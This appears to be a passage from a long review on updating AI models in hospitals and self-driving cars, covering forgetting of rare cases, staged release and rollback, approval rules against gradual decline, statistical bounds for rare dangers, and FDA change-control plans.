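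The order of the datasets also mattered. On the prostate images, the score for the first dataset fell and then recovered, probably because later datasets happened to resemble it. When the researchers changed the order, scores on older datasets kept declining. Hospitals can't plan scanner purchases around the software, so a good result from one order is weak evidence of how the software will perform there.

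### When new diseases are added

In *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification*, Verma, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested twelve methods that store no old images. Their network learned to classify scans of the retina in three rounds. The first covered healthy eyes and choroidal neovascularisation (CNV), in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina and can destroy central vision. The second added swelling caused by diabetes, and the third added drusen, small deposits under the retina.

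| Method | Healthy and CNV | Diabetic swelling | Drusen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| EWC | 0.0% | 0.1% | 94.5% | 31.5% |
| Added components for each round (EFT) | 61.5% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Generated replay (BIR) | 10.5% | 78.4% | 97.1% | 62.0% |
| All images together | 99.5% | 97.5% | 75.3% | 90.8% |

BIR had the best average of the twelve methods but misread almost 90% of the images from the first round. Half of the first-round images showed CNV, so even if all of BIR's correct answers had been on CNV images, it would have recognised only about 21% of the CNV images. EFT had a much lower average but classified far more of the first-round images correctly. The published scores combine CNV and healthy eyes, so a clinic couldn't use them to tell which method is less dangerous.

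Training on all the images together was far better overall, but its accuracy was lowest on drusen, the smallest class at 8% of the training images. That may be because drusen are harder to recognise, but it also fits the earlier warning that full retraining doesn't guarantee accuracy on uncommon cases.

Verma and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they dismiss full retraining as unrealistic because storing old images would violate patients' privacy. Many hospitals keep scans as part of patients' records, and whether they may train models on them depends on the law and on consent.

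In *Continual Learning for Histopathology Image Classification in Class-Incremental Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Ralescu (2026) tested methods that store old images and methods that don't. They used 100,000 small images of bowel tissue in nine classes, which their networks learned three at a time. The best replay method, DER++, stored 500 old images. The best method without storage, DualPrompt, froze a large pretrained network and learned only a small set of extra inputs, called prompts.

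| | DER++ (replay) | DualPrompt (no storage) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 94.77% | 88.97% |
| Forgetting, in percentage points | 3.66 | 7.70 |
| Tumour images recognised | 1,414 of 1,433 | 1,166 of 1,433 |
| Training time | 17 h 44 min | 55 min |

Replay took about 19 times as long as DualPrompt, partly because it made 50 passes through the data instead of five. A hospital that updates its software once a year could easily spare 18 hours on one processor, but replay also requires keeping patients' images, which is a more serious drawback.

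The accuracy gap is uncertain because it comes from three runs of each method, falls just short of statistical significance on a standard test (p = 0.054), and is between methods that used different kinds of network.

This is one of the few studies to count errors on a dangerous class separately. Wu and colleagues emphasise that DualPrompt mistook only two tumour images for normal tissue, compared with six for DER++. But software that labels a tumour as debris would also fail to raise an alarm. Counting every wrong label, DualPrompt missed 267 tumour images and DER++ missed 19. (The paper's table of precision and recall appears to have those two columns swapped, so the counts are safer to use.)

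The counts don't measure whether the networks would forget tumours, because both learned the tumour class in the last round and were not trained further. Tumour was also the most common of the nine classes, at 14% of the images.

The study does show how much the result of a single update can depend on luck. With 20 passes instead of 50, DER++ averaged 75.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, so at least one run must have ended below 50%. A hospital that trained its software only once with those settings could get a version that works well or one that is useless.

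### Medical models in daily use

In the image experiments, researchers fed existing collections to the networks in stages. Evidence from working hospitals is much harder to find. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* explains that developers normally freeze a medical model when they deploy it, and that there are few examples of periodic updates afterwards.

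*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* came closer to daily use by replaying past records in order from March 2019 to August 2020, a period that includes the start of the covid-19 pandemic. The researchers checked their models each simulated day, and compared updating them every 7 to 60 days with updating them after detecting a shift in the data. This tests the timing of updates more realistically than a few fixed rounds of training do, but a simulation can't show how doctors would respond to a model that keeps changing.

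*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes NeoMedSys, a platform for updating AI software in the clinic. Radiologists correct the software's labels and outlines on new scans, and the platform uses the corrected scans for retraining almost immediately, under human oversight. This could help with rare cases, because a radiologist who spots a danger the software missed can add it to the training data the same day. However, if radiologists mostly correct scans that the software has already flagged, the dangers it misses will stay out of the training data.

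Other medical studies report small losses, but only as averages. *Design and Internal Validation of an AI‐Assisted Clinical Decision Support System* describes software for remote consultations in rural Rajasthan, which learned from patient records in batches. Its accuracy stayed within 0.7 percentage points of full retraining, though the last stage, with 8,000 records, was a projection. The whole dataset had 4,401 records, so a condition that affects one patient in 1,000 would appear only about four times. *HCLmNet* (Bappi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports an average forgetting score of 0.08 for a model that predicts lung cancer survival.

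### Updating a driving planner

A self-driving car's planner is the software that uses the positions of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and lanes to choose a path. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an updated planner is better than the version already in service. They trained two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, in turn on seven groups of recorded scenes, such as following another car or waiting for pedestrians. They tried four training methods, with two random seeds and a reversed order of groups, for 24 runs in total.

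After each run, the planner drove a simulated car through 56 scenes lasting 20 seconds each. To pass a scene, it had to avoid causing a collision, stay on the drivable part of the road, drive in the right direction, and make some progress. The original PlanTF passed 32 scenes and the original Diffusion Planner passed 48. The table shows how many passes each planner lost and gained in the main run.

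| Training method | PlanTF: lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 9 / 3 | 1 / 3 |

None of the 24 runs measurably improved on the original planner. Over its twelve runs, PlanTF lost 146 passes, or 38% of those it started with, and gained 56. Diffusion Planner did about as well as before with replay or gradient projection. On a larger set of 630 scenes, though, its driving scores with those methods were 0.820 and 0.829, slightly below the original's 0.851.

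Some of these changes are due to chance, since two runs of the same method with different seeds had different outcomes on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes. But chance alone wouldn't produce so many more losses than gains.

Learning the groups one after another explains only part of the lost performance. Training on all seven groups together recovered much of it but still didn't beat the original planners. A likely reason is that the planners learn by imitating recorded drivers, and a path closer to the recording doesn't always lead to better driving. Six of the twelve PlanTF updates planned paths closer to the recorded ones than the original planner did, but all twelve scored worse in the driving simulation, so a company that checked only path error would have approved six worse planners.

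Backward transfer would not have shown the problem either, because on average PlanTF already drove worse than the original just after training on each group. Later training made PlanTF lose 116 passes and gain 117 on groups it had learned earlier, so the net change was almost zero.

Most of the harm to Diffusion Planner came from one update. Training adapters on the "stationary" group without protection lowered its driving score by 0.468 when that group came last. When the group came earlier, the next update largely reversed the drop. Replay and gradient projection prevented the drop unless the stationary group came first. They failed in that case because neither method had anything stored yet. The hospital should therefore fill its buffer from the archive before the first update.

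Li and colleagues also tested the planners on high-speed scenes, which they left out of every update. With replay, Diffusion Planner's path error on these scenes rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres, although forgetting on the groups it trained on amounted to only 0.3 metres. More than half of the rise had appeared by the end of the first update, when the researchers also switched to a different version of the weights, so training may not explain all of it. The result still suggests that updates could make a planner worse at handling dangers that developers haven't identified.

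The study can't show whether a car became worse at stopping for pedestrians, because each group had only eight scenes in the main test. Even eight passes out of eight would leave a possible failure rate of up to 31%. The group names are also imprecise, since in five of the seven groups fewer than 5% of the training samples were of the named type. The data came from regrouped public recordings, not from successive months of a fleet in service, so the results don't show what a car company's own checks would catch.

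### Rare objects on the road

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, come closest to measuring the loss of rare cases directly. They studied vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text. Developers hope these models' general knowledge will help a car deal with unusual situations, but they first have to train the models on driving data, which can erase some of that knowledge.

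The researchers built a test from 1,000 unusual road scenes. They gave each thing in a scene a rarity score:

rarity ≈ log(number of images / number of images that contain it)

With natural logarithms, an object that appears in half of 200,000 images scores 0.7, and one that appears in only ten scores 9.9. The researchers added up the scores for each scene, adjusted the totals for scenes with long lists of objects, and picked the test scenes by hand from the top 1.25%. The table shows how further training affected Qwen2.5VL, a model with 3 billion weights.

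| Training on driving data | Score on traffic questions | Noteworthy objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 36.8% |
| All weights | 35.4 | 23.6% |
| Low-rank adapter | 22.3 | 23.8% |
| The researchers' method | 41.0 | 29.0% |

Training all the weights made the model better at traffic questions but worse at pointing out unusual objects, a loss that testing only on the traffic questions would have missed. Training a low-rank adapter caused just as large a loss and didn't improve the traffic answers. The study's proposed method, which keeps the original weights frozen and chooses among several adapters for each scene, did best on the traffic questions, but its score for pointing out unusual objects still fell by about a fifth.

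The result supports the concern that a model can improve at its main job while forgetting rare cases, but it has limits. Another language model graded the answers, giving half marks for vague mentions. The trained models may also have written shorter descriptions and left out objects they could still recognise. Mao and colleagues measured one round of training on a general model, so they measured the loss of knowledge the model had before it learned to drive. Some of their rare objects, such as geese, are also less critical than others.

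A driving model may mention an object but not brake for it. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) tests for this by inserting a rare object into a driving scene, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the model changes its choice of action. Running a similar test before and after each update would be more useful to a car company than listing the objects the model mentions.

Two other driving studies did not test whether updates make a model forget rare cases. *LiloDriver* (2025) added four rare types of scene to a planner's memory while keeping the network that interprets scenes fixed, and found that performance on common scenes stayed stable. That is encouraging for adding rare cases, but the danger in most updates is that the model will forget rare cases while learning common ones. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) reports clear gains in recognising objects on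 the road, but it removed all but the ten most common classes from the data, so its accuracy figures can't include the rarest road users.

### A test for rare findings

Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi (2025), in *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning*, call it essential for safety systems to remember rare but significant events. The medical image experiments above don't test this, because their smallest disease class makes up about 8% of the images, 80 times the share of the hospital's dangerous condition. The experiments give good reasons to prefer replay or full retraining to a weight penalty, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an update is to damage the hospital's alarm.

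Researchers could use existing data to test whether a network still detects a rare disease after further training. The retina collection contains about 37,000 images of CNV. Researchers could train a network on 20,000 images, only 20 of them showing CNV, then change the contrast and grain of the remaining images to imitate a new scanner. The network would train further on 10,000 of these altered images, including ten with CNV. Thousands of CNV images would remain for testing, enough to measure even a small drop in the share that the network detects. Researchers could repeat the update with different methods and random seeds, then continue for ten updates in a row, to see which methods keep the network detecting CNV and for how long.

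Doctors may label a truly rare disease less consistently than a common one made artificially rare, and the imitation scanner might be easier to adapt to than a real one. But the results would be much more informative for the hospital than another average over all the images from each scanner.

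## Deciding whether an update may be released

Until someone runs such an experiment, the hospital has to judge each update on its own evidence. It can treat the updated software as a candidate and release it in steps:

1. Train the candidate on a copy of the software, away from patients.
2. Fix its weights, its alarm threshold and the program that prepares the images.
3. Test that exact version against the losses the hospital has decided to tolerate.
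4. Run it silently beside the old version.
5. Let it affect a few patients, then more.
6. Keep checking it against confirmed diagnoses, with the old version ready to return.

The second step is easy to skip, but a test result applies only to the version tested, and a small change to the threshold can invalidate it. The third step matters most for the rare case because it is the only one in which the hospital can gather dangerous scans in advance. It should reveal a large drop in performance on any listed case. It will probably miss small drops and unlisted dangers, and it can't show whether live images reach the software in the same form as the test images.

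### What silent running can catch

In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the candidate reads every new scan as it arrives, but radiologists don't see its output. *The silent trial* describes a model that looked for blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 in the silent run, which is no better than guessing. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The researchers found differences between the development and silent data in the babies' ages, in which kidney was blocked and in the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

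The failure harmed no one, which is a strong argument for silent running. But it affected patients in general, and a silent run may include few or no patients with a rare condition. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent run at a children's hospital that covered 1,052 admissions in six months. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 would appear about once in a run of that size, with a 35% chance of not appearing at all.

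Suppose our hospital runs its candidate silently on 10,000 scans. If the candidate raises false alarms on 2% of ordinary scans, the hospital will know that rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. But the same run will contain only about ten dangerous scans. If the candidate misses one in ten of the dangerous scans that the old version catches, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of those misses will appear in the run.

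More staged images can fill part of the gap. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for separate stress tests before software leaves shadow mode, with inputs such as scans with severe metal artefacts or anatomy unlike anything in the training data. The hospital could also feed archived scans of dangerous conditions through the live system during the silent run, which would test the whole path from scanner to alarm. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent evaluation in healthcare.

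### Staged release and the way back

A silent run can't show how people will react to the software. A radiologist may trust it too much, or start ignoring it after repeated false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* therefore places small studies with clinicians after the silent run, followed by a randomised trial and then continued surveillance. That sequence suits a new product, but a hospital could hardly run a randomised trial for every update, especially when one patient in 1,000 has the condition.

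A sensible first stage would be for the hospital to run both versions, raise an alert if either flags a scan, and collect the scans on which they disagree. The candidate could then replace the old version on one scanner in ten. Of the next 10,000 scans, the candidate alone would check about 1,000, and about one of those would show the condition. Limiting the rollout this way reduces the harm a bad update can do, but a single scan showing the condition provides almost no evidence that the update is good.

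To monitor the software, the hospital needs to trace confirmed diagnoses back to earlier scans, because counting alarms could miss even a complete failure to detect the condition. With false alarms on 2% of ordinary scans, 10,000 scans produce about 200 false alarms and at most ten true ones. If the software stopped detecting the condition altogether, the count would fall by about ten, but chance alone typically moves it by about 14. The confirmed diagnoses may arrive months after the scans. As with the critical test set, some must come from patients whose scans didn't set off the alarm.

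The hospital should decide before release what will make it switch back. One possible rule is to return to the old version if the candidate misses two of the first ten confirmed cases:

| Candidate's true sensitivity | Chance of switching back |
|---|---|
| 95% | 9% |
| 85% | 46% |
| 70% | 85% |

The rule would probably catch a collapse, but it would miss a ten-point fall more than half the time. A stricter rule that rejected a candidate for a single miss would reject 40% of the candidates that were as good as the hospital wanted.

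Keeping the old version ready means storing its threshold and image preparation along with its weights, and checking regularly that the whole system still runs. After switching back, the hospital should use the old version to reread every scan taken since the release, because some of the patients the candidate missed may still be treatable. Switching back also brings back the old version's higher error rate on images from the new scanners.

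Little is known about how well hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership, reporting and plans for withdrawing models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in practice.

### How small losses add up

Suppose the hospital lets each update lower the alarm's sensitivity by up to one percentage point compared with the version it would replace. Ten updates in a row could each pass this test and together lower sensitivity from 95% to 85%. The hospital therefore also needs a limit on the total loss from the original version.

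If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the one before, the drugs in use can get steadily worse, which drug researchers call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They judged each version by its sensitivity and its specificity, which is the share of healthy patients it correctly classifies as healthy. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points on either measure and improved on at least one.

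Even this rule allows sensitivity and specificity to both fall over successive updates. For example, one update could lower sensitivity by 2.5 points and raise specificity by 1.25, and the next could raise sensitivity by 1.25 points and lower specificity by 2.5. Each update would be acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they would lower both measures by 1.25 points.

In the first simulation, a manufacturer proposed a long series of updates of this kind. In the second, the proposed versions improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end of each run, averaged over 50 runs.

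| Rule for accepting an update | Slowly worsening updates | Updates that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Accept everything | no better than guessing | 0.711 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with the last accepted version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with every accepted version | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| The same, with credit for real improvements | 0.777 | 0.799 |

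Comparing each update only with the last version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. In the second, the original version was so poor that almost any update could beat it, so the rule that compared only with the original failed. It accepted about 42 updates, good and bad, while the rule that compared with every accepted version accepted about two. Only the last two rules did well in both simulations.

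The stricter rules also limit how many bad updates pass by luck. If 20 harmful updates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Feng and colleagues set a budget of at most 0.2 expected bad approvals in a moving window of 15 time points. Spread evenly over 15 updates, this allows each a little more than a 1% chance of being a bad approval. An update must beat each accepted version in turn, starting with the oldest, and fails at the first comparison it loses. If the rules give credit for improvements, a version that is clearly better than its predecessors increases the budget for later ones.

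Strict release rules can delay useful updates. In another simulation, the manufacturer kept retraining a weak model on more and more data, so most updates were real improvements. Every rule that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95, but average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.922 when every update went through, 0.825 under the two strict rules, and 0.574 with no updates. The extra checking would have meant more missed cases among early patients. This delay matters for our hospital because the old software already misreads the new images.

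The rules also assume that a version that is better today will still be better later. When the ranking of versions kept changing, comparing with every accepted version gave an average sensitivity of 0.687, slightly worse than the 0.712 from never updating. New scanners cause this kind of change, since the old software may be better on old images and the candidate on new ones. The hospital should therefore compare versions separately for each type of scanner. It also needs a fixed minimum standard for the scanners now in use, because a version can beat the original on images that the original reads badly and still perform poorly.

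None of these simulations involved a rare case. Most supplied at least 200 new patients at every step. The chance that 200 of the hospital's scans would include a dangerous one is less than one in five, so a rule of this kind would usually have to be applied without any new dangerous scans for measuring sensitivity.

### Testing update after update on the same scans

With so few dangerous scans, the hospital will want to reuse the same test set. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated how this can go wrong in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. They started with a model that could not be improved, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 examples and, whenever one passed, went further in the same direction. Each test had a nominal error rate of 10%.

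At least one inferior version passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average, although the tests indicated that it had risen by at least 0.02.

Their remedy is to tell the developer only whether a version passed, and to share one 10% error allowance among all the tests that might follow. Sharing it equally is wasteful because which test comes next depends on which earlier updates passed. With 15 updates, there are 32,767 possible tests, and each would get almost none of the allowance. Their better procedures transfer a passed version's share to later tests and account for the tendency of successive versions to make the same mistakes. In a second simulation, with 800 test examples and updates that were mostly improvements, equal sharing approved an average of two updates, while the best procedure approved 5.5.

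So the engineers should learn only one thing from the hospital's held-back test set, which is whether the candidate passed.

### Accepting an update only when a bound holds

A stricter approach puts the safety condition inside the training algorithm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, design algorithms that must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

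D is the data, a(D) is the model the algorithm returns, and g measures bad behaviour, where any value above zero is unacceptable. The hospital could define g as the miss rate on dangerous scans minus the highest miss rate it will tolerate. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm may return an unacceptable model at most 5% of the time.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to choose a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test. It uses the second part to calculate a statistical upper limit on g. If the limit is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns no solution, and the old model stays in service.

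Thomas and colleagues tried this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The task was to adjust how much insulin a patient injects before a meal without making low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that did make it more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The high-confidence algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original treatment with one to five months of data.

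The result is impressive, but a simulated patient eats every day and so produces evidence about blood sugar every day. A rare danger does not. One standard limit, Hoeffding's inequality, is

true miss rate ≤ observed miss rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of dangerous scans tested. With δ at 0.05, the added margin is 39 percentage points for ten scans, 12 for 100 and 2.2 for 3,000. To bring it down to one point, the hospital would need about 15,000 dangerous scans, or 15 million ordinary ones to find them among.

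The exact formula behind the rule of three gives a much tighter bound when the software misses nothing, but it still takes 59 dangerous scans without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. With only ten such scans, no candidate can pass, however good it is. Requiring high confidence for every update then freezes the model, and the old version stays in use even though it might fail the same test.

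Repeated updates make the problem worse because δ applies to each one separately. If the hospital wants a total risk of 5% over 20 updates, it can allow 0.25% for each. It then needs about 600 dangerous scans without a miss to show a miss rate below 1%, compared with about 300 for a single update.

These limits also hold only if the test scans are a random sample of the cases the software will face. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that test examples therefore cannot be chosen by judgement. Textbook cases borrowed from other hospitals may be much easier than the hospital's own, and no formula corrects for that. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the method also does not cover harms its user never thought to specify.

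A guarantee on average performance is easier to get. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) combines a frozen model with one that is retrained regularly, using a simple formula to weight their scores. Because the weights can always move back to the frozen model alone, the combined model's average error provably exceeds the frozen model's by no more than a chosen amount, however the data change. The method was tested by replaying eight years of hospital admissions to predict a chronic lung disease, with that amount set at 5% of the frozen model's initial error. The combined model's AUC was about 0.925, compared with 0.904 for the frozen model.

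About 2.6% of those admissions involved the disease, making it some 25 times as common as the hospital's dangerous condition. The guarantee can also hold when the model forgets the rare case. The measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Suppose an update lowers the estimated probability of danger from 1% to 0.5% on each of 999 ordinary scans. Those small gains are enough to offset a fall from 90% to 0.6% on the one dangerous scan, so the average error does not rise.

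*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) adds the option of giving no prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. The average loss then can't exceed that fixed loss by more than a small margin, provided that conditions change gradually and that the hospital learns the right answer for the patients it monitors. This could be useful after a change of scanner, since the method learns to abstain more when drops in performance are common. But it decides at random which patients get no prediction, so a dangerous scan unlike the software's training data is no more likely to go to a radiologist than any other.

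### A fixed detector beside the learning model

The hospital could instead add a separate detector for the rare, dangerous condition, so that catching it no longer depends on the learning model alone. The detector would be a written rule or a small frozen network, and the hospital would raise the alarm if either system flagged a scan. Updates could then change everything except the detector.

In the two-weight model, the detector could be a rule that sounds the alarm whenever x2 is above 0.5. It catches the rare input whatever training does to w1 and w2. The rule has to read x2 directly, because if it reads a value calculated by the learning network, an update can change that value and stop the alarm from sounding. Freezing only the last layer of a network leaves the same problem, because all the layers below it can still change.

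A written rule is also easier to inspect and repair than a network. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes a set of rules that warn doctors about interactions between drugs and laboratory tests. The first version caught 76% of them. The team traced the misses to bugs, fixed those, and went on until the system made no mistakes on its real and fictitious test patients. (The perfect score comes from the same cycle of testing and repair, so it isn't an estimate for new patients.)

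But fixed rules fail too, and they can fail silently. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) collected nine cases from different healthcare organisations in which medication alerts appeared when they shouldn't have or failed to appear when they should. A common cause was that the list of ways a patient might take a drug wrongly included routes that don't carry it through the whole body. Nine cases can't show how often such failures happen.

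A detector that reads images becomes outdated for the same reason as the hospital's old software. If a new scanner records x2 as 0.4 where the old one recorded 1, the rule never raises an alarm, even though nobody has changed it. The condition may also start to appear in patients unlike those the rule was written for. Rules for language are even harder to write. A rule that makes the chat assistant give emergency advice at the words "chest pain" would miss the man who wrote that his chest had felt tight since the morning.

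The hospital should therefore test the detector again whenever it changes a scanner, its settings or the image format. Scanning a standard test object every week would reveal some changes in contrast before they caused an error on a patient's scan. If the detector needs adjusting, the adjusted version should go through the same release steps as an update to the learning model.

This protection depends on how well the detector performs alone. If it catches 80% of dangerous scans, the combined alarm will catch at least 80% while the detector still works, however much the learning model forgets. That is well below 95%, but much better than having no minimum. Like running two models together, adding the detector causes extra false alarms.

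The detector can also hide forgetting. Suppose the learning model catches 95% of dangerous scans, the detector catches 80%, and they make their mistakes independently. Together they catch 99%. If an update cuts the learning model to 50%, the combined figure falls only to 90%. In practice both systems probably struggle with the same faint cases, so the combined figures would be lower. The hospital should run the critical test on the learning model alone.

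## Why regulators and operators prefer frozen models

Even if the update passes all these tests, the hospital may not be allowed to install it. Software that raises alarms about patients is normally a medical device, and regulators authorise a particular version of it. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu (2024) found reports of retraining on new data for fewer than 2% of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved.

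The argument for freezing has four premises:

1. A regulator's approval rests on evidence about the version the manufacturer tested.
2. Nobody can tell from the weights how an update has changed a model's behaviour.
3. Rare cases are too few to retest a model after every change.
4. Someone must answer for the version in use.

All four are largely true, but they support freezing a model between tested updates much better than they support freezing it for good.

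### Approval covers one version

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at a point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. A model that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed, which *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes as a safety concern. If the hospital's software caught 95% of dangerous scans in the manufacturer's tests, that figure applies to the weights that were tested and may not hold after an update changes them.

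However, a regulator can approve a procedure for producing new versions instead of a single version. Flu vaccine makers, for example, change the strains from year to year without repeating every trial. Training a network is less predictable than changing a vaccine's strains, as the wide variation between runs in the bowel tissue experiment showed. The procedure therefore has to include a test of every version it produces, and a regulator who approves the procedure is mostly approving that test.

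The manufacturer's evidence also depends on the inputs. If the 95% figure came from scans made on the old machines, it stopped being reliable when the hospital replaced those machines, even though the model's weights had not changed.

### Nobody can read an update from the weights

When a programmer edits one rule in ordinary software, a reviewer can often trace which other parts use that rule. But a training step may change every weight in a network, and even the gradients at the start of an update are a poor predictor of forgetting, so a reviewer has to run the new version to find out what it does.

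The original version of the network was also opaque, and the regulator accepted it because of its test results. Opacity is therefore a reason to test every version, but not to prefer the old one.

The old version has a record in service. Suppose it has processed 300,000 scans, about 300 of which showed the condition, and the hospital has traced the diagnoses. That is more evidence about the rare case than most new versions will have on the day of release, and it's probably the best reason to leave a working model alone. The hospital can give the new version part of this advantage by running it on the same 300 scans, provided it wasn't trained on them. But this test can't show how radiologists would have responded to the new version's alarms.

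### Too few rare cases to retest

Suppose the hospital reads 50,000 scans a year, about 50 of which show the condition. If it updates the software monthly and tests each version on new scans, it has about four scans with the condition per update. Catching all four shows only that the miss rate is below 53%, with 95% confidence. If it updates once a year, it has about 50 such scans, and catching them all lowers that limit to 5.8%.

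This is a good argument for updating rarely, but a weaker one against updating at all, because a vendor that supplies 100 such hospitals could collect about 5,000 scans of dangerous cases a year if the hospitals shared them.

If the hospital has too few dangerous scans from its new machines to show that the update is safe, it also has too few to show that the frozen model still works on those scans. But regulators mostly ask for evidence before a change and ask for much less while the software stays the same, so the hospital has to overcome the shortage of scans only if it wants to update the model.

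### Someone has to answer for each version

If the software misses a disease on a patient's scan, investigators need to know which version analyzed the scan and be able to rerun that version. A device that learned separately in 200 hospitals and changed every night would have 73,000 versions a year.

Storing every version is feasible. A network with 30 million weights needs about 120 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so a year of versions would fill about nine terabytes. But the archive helps investigators only after a failure. If each update installs automatically overnight, no one has a chance to inspect a bad version and reject it.

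Frozen models have an accountability gap too. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a system for overseeing medical AI after release, points out that gradual decline in a model's performance isn't a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it. A manager who approves a harmful update is easy to identify, but when an outdated model stays in service, there may be no decision to investigate. This probably makes operators more reluctant to update than patients' interests alone would justify.

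### Frozen models get worse too

Freezing protects patients only while the model's surroundings stay much the same, and several studies have measured what happens when they change. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) tested models on nine years of admissions to US veterans' hospitals. The models ranked patients by risk about as well as before but increasingly overestimated the risk. Their AUC would barely change, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would go off for more and more patients who didn't need it.

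In the eight-year replay of admissions for chronic lung disease, the frozen model did slightly worse alone than when combined with a regularly retrained model.

Moving a model to a new site can reduce its performance more. Wu tested models that detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and found that their AUC fell by as much as 0.18 at new sites. Retraining on data from the new site raised AUC by up to 0.23, though not necessarily in the model with the largest drop. Replacing a hospital's scanners can change the images in a similar way. These results are averages over all patients, so they don't show whether a frozen model gets worse at detecting rare cases faster than common ones.

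Whether the hospital should update depends on how far the old version has declined and how likely a bad update is to get through the tests. Call that probability q. On average, updating catches more dangerous scans if

q < (s_good − s_frozen) / (s_good − s_bad)

where s_frozen is the share of dangerous scans the old version now catches, s_good is the share a successful update would catch, and s_bad is the share left after an update that forgets the condition. Take 95% for s_good and 30% for s_bad, as in the earlier invented example where the alarm caught three of ten. If the old version now catches 85%, updating is better as long as q is below about 15%. If it still catches 93%, q has to be below about 3%.

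The formula assumes that a bad version stays in service as long as a good one would. Close monitoring shortens the bad version's time in service and makes updating more attractive. The formula also gives equal weight to patients missed because of an update and patients missed for lack of one. A regulator may reasonably judge the first kind of miss more harshly, but would then have to accept more missed patients overall.

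The *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank* suggests a compromise in which developers could let a device learn in a low-risk setting, then freeze the model once its training is acceptable and collect data for the next planned version. Most official rules that let models change allow something close to this.

### United States

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device normally has to send the FDA a new submission. Since 2022, US law has also let the FDA authorise certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 edition keeps:

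- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the changed device should perform.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow a plan is meant to be. In one, the manufacturer of software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays retrains it to catch more misplaced tubes and makes it work with additional X-ray machines. The plan covers these changes, which are close to what our hospital needs. But when the manufacturer uses the same images to teach the software to find collapsed lungs, it needs a new submission because the plan didn't mention that change. In another example, a manufacturer makes a planned change to ventilator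 software but needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard, the method for deciding the right answers.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA may seize it or seek an injunction. A version that fails its tests because of the change itself must not go into service.

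The 2024 guidance also guards against a series of small losses. Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, much like the release rules that did best in the simulations. The protection is less complete across products. Most AI devices reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, and the comparison must use that device as it was before any changes under a plan. But once the FDA clears an updated version in a later submission, manufacturers can compare other devices with that version, so small losses could still build up from one product to the next.

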